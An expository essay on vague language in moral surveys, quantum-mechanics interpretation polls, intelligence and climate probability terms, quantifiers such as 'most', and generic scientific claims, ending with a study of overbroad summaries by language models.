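Psychologists have asked people more directly whether moral statements state facts. In 2008 Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked people to call a statement true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". They also asked whether there can be a correct answer about its truth. Pölzler and Wright describe these questions in their 2019 review of such methods, *Empirical Research on Folk Moral Objectivism*. The first question is a poor one because its options overlap, since a person can hold the opinion that slavery is wrong and also think that opinion is true. Beebe also finds conceptual faults in many of the tools researchers have used.

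Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to improve on earlier studies. They argue that non-cognitivism predicts that competent speakers who reflect on moral sentences will think these sentences do not aim to represent how things morally are. They tested this prediction in a new study, and participants' answers strongly contradicted it. In a separate survey, *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2020), they explained the main philosophical positions to people in the United States and asked them to choose among them. About 75 per cent of the choices were anti-realist, and many participants thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends on their own beliefs and their society's.

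The two results fit together if people think that "Stealing is wrong" is true or false only by a standard that somebody holds. That position is closer to the standard-relative view than to Ayer's view or the realists'. The samples included many students, who may be more inclined to anti-realism than other people.

Participants may also misunderstand the questions. *Misunderstanding Metaethics* argues that most of them don't interpret such questions as researchers intend, and *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) adds that the experimenters' distinctions do not quite match those of philosophers. Even clear answers could be wrong. People used the word "water" competently for thousands of years before anyone knew what water was made of, and doctors may use "safe" competently while being wrong about what makes a drug safe.

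## What physicists disagree about when they disagree about interpretations

Physicists can use a theory competently, as doctors do the word "safe", and still disagree about what it commits them to. They have calculated with quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms, electrons and light, for a century, and they agree on the results but not on what the calculations describe. An account of what they describe is called an interpretation. The most popular one, the Copenhagen interpretation, is named after the university where Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg worked out their ideas in the 1920s. Surveys of physicists suggest that the sentence "The Copenhagen interpretation is correct" doesn't yet express a single proposition that could have a probability.

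The dispute shows up even in a simple case. An atom is in a closed box, and physicists describe it by a wavefunction with two parts, one for the left half of the box and one for the right. Squaring the size of each part gives the probability of finding the atom on that side, say 0.7 for the left and 0.3 for the right. Until someone looks, the wavefunction changes smoothly, according to an equation Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. When someone looks, the atom turns up on one side only. According to many textbooks, the wavefunction then "collapses", leaving only the part for that side.

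### What the surveys asked

In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reports the 1,101 replies. The Copenhagen interpretation was the most popular, with 36 per cent choosing it as the best. When rating their confidence, respondents could say that their choice was correct, that it was adequate, or that it was only the best they knew of or a useful tool in some situations. Just 24 per cent said it was correct.

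Supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation also disagreed about the wavefunction. Of these, 29 per cent said it represents something real, and 63 per cent said it is only information about the probabilities of results. These groups can't mean the same thing by "collapse". To the first group, collapse is something that happens to the atom, while to the second it is more like replacing a weather forecast with the weather observed on the day.

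In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) asked readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society which interpretation is "most likely to be correct", and 35.7 per cent of the 1,675 participants chose Copenhagen. The result is almost the same as *Nature*'s, although this question is about probability rather than which interpretation is best. But a physicist who gives Copenhagen a probability of 0.3 and every rival a lower one should still choose it, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

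The definition of Copenhagen varies from poll to poll. Afshordi and colleagues defined it as the view that a wavefunction with many states collapses to one of them when someone measures the object. In *Has Anything Changed?*, a small poll of Czech researchers, Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025) defined it as the view that quantum mechanics describes the microscopic world completely and that a measurement is an intervention from the classical world. A physicist who thinks that wavefunctions collapse but that the theory leaves something out should accept the first definition and reject the second. Jedlička and colleagues add that Heisenberg introduced the name only in 1955, and that he and Bohr seem to have disagreed about the role of measurement.

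*Nature*'s questionnaire had a similar problem with another option, which combined the many-worlds interpretation with "consistent histories" and got 15 per cent. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. Consistent histories is an approach to deciding which classical questions physicists can consistently ask about a quantum system. The journal later published a correction because consistent histories doesn't involve branching into different worlds. When Afshordi and colleagues listed the two separately, many-worlds got 11.0 per cent and consistent histories got 5.2 per cent.

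The word "correct" is no clearer than the names. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2025) distinguishes three jobs that physicists expect an interpretation to do: tell them what the mathematics represents, supplement or alter the equations, or guide research. A claim about what the mathematics represents might be true or false, and experiments can test some altered equations. But a guide to research is fruitful or unfruitful, and calling it "correct" is only loose praise.

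Afshordi and colleagues also asked what "the big bang" implies. Of the respondents, 68.4 per cent took it to mean a theory that the universe evolved from a hot, dense state, which leaves open whether time had a beginning. Another 19.5 per cent took it to mean a beginning of time with a singularity, a state of infinite density, and 4.5 per cent a beginning of time without one. One participant wrote, "This is a terminology question." In an earlier, smaller survey of 85 scientists at a conference in Copenhagen, 68 per cent also chose the hot, dense state, but only 11 per cent chose a beginning with a singularity.

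That participant was right. The answers don't show how many physicists believe that time began, because someone who uses "big bang" for the hot, dense state may still think there was a first moment. Replacing the phrase with two claims removes the confusion and lets each have its own probability. There is strong evidence, including the amounts of light elements in the universe and the faint radiation that fills the sky, that it was once hot and dense, so a physicist can give that claim a probability close to 1. The same evidence doesn't settle whether time began, and she might give the claim that it did a probability of 0.5.

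### A law with the word "measurement" in it

Even if every survey defined Copenhagen as collapse on measurement, the definition would still depend on what counts as a measurement. The physicist John Bell made this complaint in *Against 'measurement'* (1990). He asked for a theory stated entirely in mathematical terms, with nothing left to the physicist's discretion until approximations are needed. He listed ten words that are useful in applications but have no place in an exact statement of the theory: system, apparatus, environment, microscopic, macroscopic, reversible, irreversible, observable, information and measurement. He thought "measurement" was the worst and wanted physicists to ban it from quantum mechanics.

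A textbook by Paul Dirac says that a measurement always makes a system jump into a state with a definite value of the measured quantity. Bell asked what qualifies a physical system to be the measurer, and whether the wavefunction of the world could first jump when a single-celled creature appeared or only once someone had a PhD. He also complained that the everyday word "measurement" is misleading, because measuring a table reveals a length it already had, whereas Bohr had insisted that in quantum experiments the apparatus helps produce the result.

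The word "measurement" matters because quantum theory has two rules for how a wavefunction changes, and they give different predictions. Suppose physicists fire atoms one at a time at a barrier with two slits. At the centre of a screen behind the barrier, the two parts of the wavefunction, one from each slit, have the same value, *a*. If nothing measured the atom on its way, physicists add the two parts and then square the sum, so the chance of the atom landing there is proportional to (a + a)² = 4a². If something measured which slit it went through, they square each part and then add, which gives a² + a² = 2a².

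Suppose that a single air molecule bounced off the atom as it passed the slits. If that counts as a measurement, the atom is half as likely to land at the centre as it would be otherwise. Until someone says whether it counts, the rule doesn't supply a probability. A vague word in a law of nature is more troublesome than "tall" because it leaves open what will happen. People who disagree about the cut-off for "tall" can still agree on Anna's height and on how she will look next to a door.

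Physicists can avoid the question in this case by including the air molecule in the quantum description. Let r be a number that measures how similar the molecule's final states are after meeting an atom at one slit and at the other. The chance of the atom landing at the centre is then proportional to

2a²(1 + r).

If the molecule ends up in the same state either way, r is 1 and the result is 4a². If its two final states are completely distinguishable, r is 0 and the result is 2a². An intermediate r of 0.5 gives 3a². Physicists call this loss of interference decoherence, and they can calculate it without deciding whether the collision was a measurement. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, Wallace (2026) argues that modern quantum mechanics treats measurement as a physical process like any other and gives the word no special role.

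Bell agreed that such calculations are fine "for all practical purposes", but he denied that they explain why an experiment has one result. Even when r is 0, the wavefunction has a part for each slit. The mathematics describes one part *and* the other, but physicists start to talk as if it described one *or* the other. Bell thought that replacing "and" with "or" changes the theory, and that physicists should say so.

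Many physicists think some questions about unobserved atoms and electrons have no answer. *Nature* asked physicists whether an unobserved electron in a double-slit experiment goes through both slits. According to *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, Scientific American's reprint of the *Nature* article, 31 per cent said that it does, 14 per cent said that it doesn't, and 48 per cent called the question meaningless. Whether the question is meaningful depends partly on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. In interpretations where particles always have exact positions, for example, the electron goes through one slit or the other.

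### Halvorson's reply

Bell had made much the same complaint in a short 1973 paper, in terms of "subject" and "object". The philosophers Hans Halvorson and Jeremy Butterfield debate it in *John Bell on 'Subject and Object'* (2021). Halvorson denies that quantum mechanics is fundamentally about measurements. In his view, every theory needs a user, who decides what to describe and when, but a theory is not about its user in the way that quantum mechanics is about electrons. A theory therefore doesn't have to define "user", just as a map doesn't have to define "map-reader".

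He supports this with the pilot-wave theory of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, which Bell admired. In this theory, particles always have exact positions and a wave guides their motion. But a physicist who applies it must still choose which particles to include and what forces act on them. If having to make these choices makes a theory ambiguous, then pilot-wave theory is ambiguous too.

Butterfield replies that Bell's complaint is about something else. In classical physics, it seems a physicist can include the measuring device in her description and work out where its pointer will end up, but there is an argument that she can't do this in quantum mechanics. Schrödinger imagined a device that would kill a cat if, for example, an atom turned out to be on the left. Applying his equation to the atom, the device and the cat gives a wavefunction with a part for a dead cat and a part for a living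 one, and the equation never removes either.

Halvorson answers with an idea he finds in Bohr, that a wavefunction gives probabilities only together with a "classical context", a choice of which quantities to treat as having exact values, such as position or momentum. On this account, "The atom is on the left" is incomplete without a context, just as "The flashes happened at the same time" is incomplete without a frame of reference. The comparison is only partly right, because naming a frame settles whether the flashes were simultaneous, whereas choosing position as the context gives only the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. That choice doesn't explain why the atom is then on just one side, which is what Butterfield wanted to know.

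Halvorson allows that leaving the moment of collapse to the physicist would be a real fault if it led to inconsistent descriptions. He thinks this fault doesn't arise because standard quantum mechanics contains no rule about collapse. He also asks how to tell harmless discretion from harmful discretion. One possible test is whether the physicist's choice would change the probability of a result in a way that approximation couldn't explain. A physicist who leaves distant particles out of a calculation can add them later and get a better answer. But if collapse is a physical event, she can't work out where to put it by doing a larger calculation, and a sufficiently delicate experiment could show that she had put it in the wrong place. By this test, Bell's complaint is fair against anyone who thinks that measurements physically collapse wavefunctions, which seems to include many of the 29 per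 cent. It has much less force against those who think the wavefunction is only information.

### How many worlds?

The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that wavefunctions never collapse. In his theory, when a device measures the atom in the box, the wavefunction develops one part in which the device reads "left" and another in which it reads "right", and both are real. Everett usually called these parts branches, and later writers called them worlds. No law in the theory mentions measurement, so Bell's complaint doesn't apply to it, but the word "world" is also vague.

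Wallace's *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011) argues that the question of how many worlds there are has no answer, and compares it to asking how many experiences you had yesterday. Branching happens whenever a process magnifies a microscopic difference until decoherence sets in. Laboratory experiments do this, as do radiation that damages a cell and any chaotic process, such as the weather. Physicists can divide the resulting wavefunction coarsely or finely. If they divide it too finely, the pieces interfere noticeably and no longer behave like separate worlds, but there is no exact point at which this starts.

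Not everything about the branches is this vague. Wallace points out that the total weight of the branches in which tomorrow is sunny (the sum of the squared sizes of those parts of the wavefunction) is very nearly exact. It might be 0.7, no matter how finely we divide the branches.

Critics reject the idea that the number of worlds can be indefinite. *Are there really many worlds in the "Many-worlds interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics?* (2020) argues that if a measurement really splits one world into several, these are distinct objects and their number must be well defined at every moment. It concludes that Everett probably didn't mean literal splitting. *A case study in fooling oneself*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, goes further and calls an indefinite number of worlds self-contradictory. It argues that the world around us definitely exists, and that whatever definitely exists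 exists a definite number of times.

The last step doesn't follow. A climber can be quite certain that she is standing on a mountain even if nobody can say exactly how many mountains the range contains, because it is unclear whether some lesser summits count separately. The post also discusses another user's comparison of worlds to the ink blots in a messy picture. The post's response is that the picture is a file of 314 by 410 pixels, so anyone who defines "blot" precisely will get an exact count. Wallace could agree with that, since a physicist who fixes a grain for dividing the wavefunction will also get an exact count. He claims that nothing in nature makes one grain the right one.

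A better objection concerns probability. The post holds that if every possibility is actual, the probability of a result must be how often it occurs among the worlds, which requires a number of worlds. If we count one world for each reading of the device, "left" has a probability of 1/2, but experiments give 0.7. If we also distinguish worlds by tiny differences in the surrounding air, we might count 10 worlds with "left" and 990 with "right", which gives "left" a probability of 0.01. The probability we get by counting depends on how finely we distinguish worlds, so Everett's followers have to use the weights instead. They then have to explain why someone who is sure that both results will occur should be 70% confident of "left". Gibney lists this problem among the theory's drawbacks, and an exact number of worlds would not solve it.

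Some supporters do give a number. *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015) describes a proposal that David Deutsch made in 1985, in which the number of worlds is infinite and never changes. A measurement divides the worlds into groups whose sizes match the probabilities. According to *Everettian mechanics with hyperfinitely many worlds* (2021), Everett himself accepted an uncountable infinity of worlds in a recorded discussion in 1962. *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World* (2024) presents a model with precisely defined branches. Under these proposals, the question "How many worlds are there?" has an answer, but the answer depends on which proposal one adopts.

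The exact number of worlds hardly matters to the probability that Everett was right. "There is more than one world" has the same truth value on every reasonable way of dividing the wavefunction, just as "Snow is white" is true on every reasonable way of making its words precise. A physicist can therefore give the claim a probability and ignore the vagueness of "world".

### Three claims that cannot all be true

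Physicists can also stop asking which interpretation is correct and ask which exact claims are true. In 1995 the philosopher Tim Maudlin listed three claims about measurement that people find hard to give up:

- The wavefunction of a system is complete, so it fixes all the system's physical properties.
- The wavefunction always changes according to Schrödinger's equation, or one like it.
- A measurement has a single, definite result.

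Suppose a device measures the atom in the box. According to the equation, the device would end up reading "left" if the atom had certainly been on the left, and "right" if it had certainly been on the right. The equation is linear, so if the starting wavefunction is a sum of two parts, the final one is the sum of what each part would have become. The final wavefunction therefore has one part in which the device reads "left" and another in which it reads "right". If the wavefunction is complete, no further fact makes the device read one rather than the other, and the measurement has no single result.

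If the experiment were repeated with a thousand identical boxes, they would all start with the same wavefunction and, by the second claim, end with the same wavefunction. The first claim then implies that the thousand devices would be alike in every physical respect. But in reality about 700 would read "left" and 300 would read "right".

The main theories now disagree about specific claims. In pilot-wave theory, the wavefunction is an incomplete description because particles also have positions, which determine the measurement result. Everett's followers deny that a measurement has only one result. In collapse theories, Schrödinger's equation does not always hold.

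Collapse theories also show how to remove the word "measurement" from a law. In the theory of Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, which Bell describes with approval, each particle's wavefunction collapses at random moments without anyone measuring it. In the original version, a particle undergoes a collapse about once every 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A pointer made of 10²³ particles would undergo about 10 million collapses a second, and because the particles move together, a single collapse gives the whole pointer a definite position. The law replaces the textbook rule's vague word with a number that an experiment can show to be wrong. Wallace reports that tests have already ruled out many versions of these theories, and expects that experiments in the next few decades may refute or vindicate the whole class.

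The claim that "the particles also have positions" is harder to test, because physicists usually construct theories with extra variables like these to match the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics. It is still a proposition, because someone who knew every physical fact could say whether the particles have exact positions, just as she could say whether Beethoven met Berlioz.

Halvorson points out that the claims in lists like this are inconsistent only given many unstated assumptions, for instance about how mathematical objects represent physical things, so someone may reasonably refuse to say which claim she rejects. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony states one of these assumptions openly. Jaeger (2017) reports in *Measurement and Macroscopicity* that Shimony's list begins with the claim that the quantum state is an objective characterisation of the physical system.

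Supporters of Copenhagen disagree about Shimony's assumption. Those who think the wavefunction is real and collapses accept the assumption and deny that Schrödinger's equation always holds, while those who think the wavefunction is only information reject the assumption. Many of the 29 per cent would accept that a wavefunction is a physical thing that collapses when someone measures it, and most of the 63 per cent would deny this, so that can't be what both groups mean by "The Copenhagen interpretation is correct".

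### When a wavefunction represents something real

"The wavefunction represents reality" also needs a definition. When *Nature* asked respondents to choose among several descriptions of the wavefunction, 47 per cent chose a mathematical tool for predicting results and 36 per cent chose a partial or complete representation of physical reality. These options overlap, just as a map both represents a place and can be used to predict where the next village will be.

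Nicholas Harrigan and Robert Spekkens proposed a sharper test in 2010. They used λ for the complete physical state of a system. A physicist who prepares a system with a certain wavefunction may not control λ exactly, so each wavefunction has a probability distribution over the possible values of λ. If no value of λ can occur under two different wavefunctions, then λ fixes the wavefunction, and the wavefunction counts as part of reality. If some values can occur under two wavefunctions, the wavefunction is more like a description of someone's information.

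A hidden die illustrates the difference. One person is told only that the die shows an even number, and another only that the number is above three. If the die shows a 4 or a 6, both descriptions are true, so neither is a physical property that excludes the other. But no number is both even and odd, so the number showing determines which of those two descriptions applies.

In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved that wavefunctions behave like "even" and "odd", if the predictions of quantum mechanics are right and three assumptions hold:

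- Every system has some real physical state λ, whether or not anyone knows it.
- If physicists prepare two systems separately, the λ of one is independent of the λ of the other.
- The probabilities of a measurement's results depend on the systems only through their physical states.

The simplest case uses two particles and two different but overlapping wavefunctions. A physicist prepares each particle with either wavefunction, so there are four possible preparations of the pair. Suppose values of λ that fit both wavefunctions turn up at least 10 per cent of the time. Because the particles are independent, both will have such a value in at least 1 per cent of runs. In those runs the physical state of the pair fits all four preparations, so no measurement can reveal which one the physicist used.

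But quantum mechanics allows a joint measurement of the pair with four possible results, each of which has probability 0 for one of the preparations. In those runs, any result the device gives should never occur for some preparation that fits the pair's state. If physicists used all four preparations often enough, they would see results that quantum mechanics rules out. The argument works for any percentage above zero, so the two wavefunctions can't share any values of λ. For wavefunctions that are harder to tell apart, the proof uses more than two particles.

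So the claim that different wavefunctions can share a physical state is false if the assumptions are true. This doesn't refute everyone who calls the wavefunction information. Supporters of QBism think a wavefunction represents one person's degrees of belief about the results of her own observations, and they don't accept that quantum mechanics should describe an observer-independent λ. Wallace objects to QBism on other grounds, arguing that it treats "observation" as basic, although physicists need quantum mechanics to explain how their instruments work, and that it can't yet make sense of ordinary predictions such as the energy levels of hydrogen. A person can put a probability on whether separately prepared systems have independent states, but it is less clear that the question of whether a physical theory ought to describe λ can have one.

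### What "local" means

Physicists often say that Bell's 1964 theorem shows that the world is not local. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that "local" has at least three meanings here. It may mean that nobody can send a signal faster than light, a condition quantum mechanics satisfies. It may mean that measurements at distant places don't disturb each other's statistics, a condition physicists build into their field theories. Or it may mean the condition Bell used, which quantum mechanics violates.

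Suppose a source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses a setting a for her device and gets a result A, while Bob chooses b and gets B. Let λ stand for everything about the particles before the measurements that might affect the results. Bell's condition is

P(A and B, given a, b and λ) = P(A, given a and λ) × P(B, given b and λ).

In the 1980s Jon Jarrett and Abner Shimony divided Bell's locality condition into two parts. Parameter independence means that, given the particles' complete state λ, Alice's probabilities don't depend on which setting Bob chooses. Outcome independence means that, once λ and both settings are fixed, learning Bob's result doesn't change Alice's probabilities. Bell's theorem also assumes that Alice's and Bob's choices of setting are unrelated to λ.

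To get a testable limit, let each result be +1 or −1, and give Alice two settings with results A and A′ and Bob two settings with results B and B′. For any fixed results,

A × (B + B′) + A′ × (B − B′)

is either 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2. Its average therefore can't exceed 2. The same limit holds if λ fixes only probabilities, as long as Bell's condition is met. Quantum mechanics predicts averages of up to about 2.83 for some pairs of particles, and experiments agree with it. So at least one of the assumptions is false.

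In Bell's argument, λ can be the wavefunction, so particles don't need to have definite properties before anyone measures them, although accounts of the argument often say they do. Suppose the spins of two particles always come out opposite when Alice and Bob use the same setting. If λ is the wavefunction, Alice and Bob each have a probability of 1/2 of getting "up". Bell's condition would make the probability that both get "up" 1/4, but it is 0.

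The theories differ over which condition fails:

| Theory | Which of Maudlin's claims is false | What fails in Bell's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot wave | The wavefunction is complete | Parameter independence |
| Collapse | Schrödinger's equation always holds | Outcome independence |
| Many worlds | A measurement has a single result | The assumption that each measurement has one result |

When *Nature* asked whether "action at a distance" is real, 39 per cent said yes. One physicist told Gibney that this would conflict with relativity if it meant a physical influence faster than light, but that some respondents may have meant only an instant change in their information. The question has partial answers once it is split into conditions. Experiments have shown that Bell's condition fails if each measurement has one result and the settings are unrelated to λ. They haven't shown that anyone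 can signal faster than light, and they haven't settled whether parameter or outcome independence fails, though a theory must answer that question.

### The best explanation, and natural constants

A physicist who has answered all these questions may still have to judge which interpretation gives the best explanation. Wallace thinks Everett's does, because the known rivals reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics only for slow particles without radiation, and not for the quantum field theories on which most of its successes rest. Whether a rival reproduces a given prediction is a matter of fact, but how much a failure should count against a theory that physicists are still developing is not, nor is how much the many worlds in Everett's theory should count against it. In 1990 Bell cared most about exactness and saw two promising ways to achieve it, pilot-wave theories and collapse theories.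 Halvorson thinks physicists should give up Bell's demand for a description free of any point of view.

Physicists judge interpretations by different standards, much as doctors may differ in how they weigh deaths against hospital admissions. Wallace observes that experts in philosophy disagree as much about what the questions are as about the answers. "Everett's is the best interpretation" could have a probability if someone fixed the weights for range, exactness and simplicity, but most of the dispute would then be about the weights.

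The complaint that a constant of nature is "unnatural" relies on an unstated probability rather than an unstated standard. Physicists use the word for ratios that are extremely far from 1 for no known reason. The mass of the Higgs boson, for example, is about 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck mass, the scale at which they expect gravity to need a quantum theory. Many have thought that such a small ratio is too improbable to be an accident. In the survey by Afshordi and colleagues, 15.7 per cent thought that a principle such as naturalness sets the values of the constants, while 26.0 per cent called them brute facts that need no further explanation.

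The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects that calling the constant's value "improbable" presupposes a probability distribution over its possible values, which nobody has. The chance of a ratio of 10⁻¹⁷ or less would be 10⁻¹⁷ if every value between 0 and 1 were equally likely, but one half if every power of ten between 10⁻³⁴ and 1 were equally likely. We can observe only one universe, so we can't learn which distribution to use by counting how often each value occurs.

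## Vague quantities in findings, forecasts and bets

A physicist who calls a constant "unnatural" doesn't state the probability distribution that the judgment depends on. Forecasters often write "likely" or "possible" instead of giving a probability. Researchers write that "most patients" improved, and gamblers have bet hundreds of millions of dollars on a "permanent" peace. Nobody can score such claims as true or false unless writers and readers mean roughly the same thing by them.

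### A serious possibility

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 80 to 20 in favour of an attack to 80 to 20 against. He wondered whether the board had also only seemed to agree on the office's 28 earlier estimates.

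The board members disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, not about doubtful cases of "attack" such as a border skirmish. Each member had made a forecast that anyone could have scored, but the estimate they all signed can't be scored because its wording could stand for any of their probabilities. A common scoring method is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so that a lower score is better. No invasion came in 1951, so the estimate scores 0.04 if "serious possibility" meant 20 per cent, 0.42 if it meant Kent's 65, and 0.64 if it meant 80.

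Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardise the vocabulary. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, then decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. For their second chart they started from the odds and used five grades between certainty and impossibility. "Probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned writers from strengthening it with words like "serious" or "distinct".

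Even this chart has no phrase for a chance of 15 per cent, which falls between "almost certainly not" (2 to 12 per cent) and "probably not" (20 to 40 per cent). Kent also told readers that "unlikely" meant odds of about three to one against, or 25 per cent, although he listed it as a synonym of "probably not", which the chart centres on 30 per cent.

Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted. One accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and they wanted to keep phrases such as "may well" for their flavour. Kent thought these phrases suggested odds without evidence to back them. He conceded that many readers are poets too, so even a carefully chosen word may not get the message across. Wark's survey of intelligence staff, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

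*Explaining vague language* sets out the economist Barton Lipman's formal argument for Kent's side. Suppose a writer who puts an event at 30 per cent sometimes calls it "possible" and sometimes "unlikely". If one word serves the reader better, the writer should always use it. If they serve equally well, the writer loses nothing by settling on one. So when writer and reader want the same thing, varying the word for a given probability never works better than always using the same one.

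*Explaining vague language* replies that varying use is not the same thing as vagueness. Someone who calls squares "rectangles" on some days and "rhombuses" on others is using two exact words. A vague word's meaning leaves a value open, which can tell a listener how the speaker's uncertainty is spread, as "around 40" does. That is a fair defence of "around 65 per cent" against "between 60 and 70 per cent", but it is a weak defence of "serious possibility". "Around" is useful only when the listener knows which number it applies to, and the board's numbers for "serious possibility" ran from 20 to 80.

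### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also gives its probability words fixed meanings. American intelligence agencies have done the same since 2015 in a directive on analytic standards. The three vocabularies do not match:

| Phrase | Kent | US directive | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very (or highly) likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 90–100% |
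| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |

An event with a 60 per cent chance is likely under the American directive and about even for the climate panel. The panel's ranges also overlap, so a very likely event is also likely, whereas an intelligence analyst has to choose one term. The panel describes the edges of its ranges as fuzzy, so "likely" is still vague, but only for probabilities near 66 per cent.

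The panel's 2005 guidance reserved likelihood words for well-defined outcomes, a rule close in spirit to the clairvoyant test. For other findings, the panel can state its confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quantity and quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. It warns readers not to interpret confidence as a probability.

Authors have not always followed the rule. In 2007 the panel wrote that "most" of the warming since the middle of the twentieth century was very likely due to the rise in greenhouse gases from human activity. In 2013 it wrote that human influences had extremely likely caused "more than half" of the warming from 1951 to 2010. The later claim covers more causes, but it also replaces a vague quantity and a vague period with exact ones. The choice of quantity can change the probability a good deal. Suppose a scientist's best estimate of the human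 share is 100 per cent (natural causes may cool the planet, so the share can exceed 100), and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The probability that the share is more than half is 0.98. If a reader takes "most" to mean at least 80 per cent, the probability is 0.79, which is only "likely" on the panel's scale.

Defining a word in a guidance note doesn't ensure that readers will interpret it that way. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to read sentences from the panel's reports and give the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely", so both were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. When the sentences also gave the numerical range, the answers came closer to the official meaning,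 and people distinguished the terms better. The pattern held in all the samples.

In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the American intelligence vocabulary with 924 people. Readers' answers fitted the official ranges 32 per cent of the time with no guidance, and 66 per cent of the time when the range appeared in brackets after the phrase. Letting readers open the full table in a new window, or see the range by hovering over the phrase, made little difference. This counts against the proposal by Kent's early supporters to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate.

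Vague descriptions of risk can also mislead patients. By European convention, a "common" side effect affects between 1 and 10 per cent of patients. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues asked people taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, how likely they were to get constipation. Those told that it was common gave an average estimate of 34 per cent, compared with 8 per cent among those given a numerical frequency.

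In these experiments, readers did much better with a number than with a word. But a third of the answers still fell outside the range even when readers had it in front of them, so vagueness doesn't explain all of the misreading. People may doubt the forecaster, or give answers closer to the middle because they are unsure of their own reading.

### "Most", "many" and "few"

Logic textbooks usually take "most" to mean "more than half". Paul Pietroski and colleagues tested how people apply the word by flashing yellow and blue dots on a screen for a fifth of a second and asking whether most of the dots were yellow. Accuracy dropped as the two numbers drew closer. Counting the dots would remove any doubt about the answer, just as measuring a boy would remove his mother's doubt about whether he is over the limit for obesity.

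Writers use "most" differently from the textbooks. The linguist Stephanie Solt searched a large body of American English for sentences that gave the actual percentage alongside "most" or "more than half". "More than half" usually went with figures not far above 50 per cent, while "most" also went with much higher ones. A reader told that most patients improved may therefore imagine 80 per cent when the true figure is 57.

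Linguists disagree about whether a report of "most" is false when the figure is 57 per cent. On one view, "most" means "more than half", so the report is true, and readers infer a higher figure only because the writer could have said "just over half". On another, the cut-off for "most" is itself vague and somewhat above 50 per cent. The choice of cut-off can greatly change the probability of a forecast. If the share of patients who will improve is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80 per cent, the probability that most will improve is 0.75 with a cut-off of 50 per cent and 0.5 with a cut-off of 60. Both views make the claim false below 50 per cent, so a forecast of "most" can at least be scored when the share turns out to be that low.

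"Many" has no such floor. Anthea Schöller and Michael Franke tested the idea that it means roughly "more than one would expect". They asked people what numbers they expected in everyday situations, then how they would apply "many" and "few". A model with the same threshold of surprise in every situation fitted the answers reasonably well, although the numbers themselves differed widely. This would explain why five siblings are many in one country and not in another. It would also mean that a scientist who writes "many patients relapsed" is partly reporting her own expectations, and that a reader with different expectations cannot recover the number.

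Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford found that people gave similar proportions for several phrases describing small quantities, including "few" and "only a few". The phrases differed more in what they drew attention to. After "Few fans went to the match", people tend to continue with the fans who stayed at home, and after "A few fans went to the match", with those who went. A drug company and its critic could therefore use different phrases for the same 5 per cent of patients without either misstating the number.

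### Findings with no quantity at all

Scientific findings are often stated without even a vague quantity. "Exercise improves memory" doesn't specify whose memory, by how much, or compared with what. Linguists call such sentences generics, and their truth does not depend on any simple proportion. "Birds lay eggs" is true although only adult females do, while "Birds are female" is false although about half of them are.

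In 2010 Andrei Cimpian and colleagues used imaginary animals to show how badly generic sentences can mislead. Many participants who were told that 30 per cent, or even 10 per cent, of "lorches" have purple feathers accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true. But participants who were given only that sentence estimated that nearly all lorches have them. A speaker who asserts a generic on modest evidence can thus leave listeners believing something far stronger, even though both are using the sentence in the ordinary way.

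Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues reported in 2019 that 89 per cent of 1,149 articles published in eleven psychology journals in 2015 and 2016 contained at least one generic claim about the results. They also showed short descriptions of findings to online workers and undergraduates, who judged findings more important when they were stated generically. Journals and authors that want attention therefore have a reason to leave out the limits of a finding.

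Summaries can also drop the limits on a finding. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They counted a summary as too broad if, for example, it turned a result about the people in the study into a generic claim, or changed a past-tense report ("the drug reduced pain") to the present tense ("the drug reduces pain"). Three of the models did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models. The models tested are now well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

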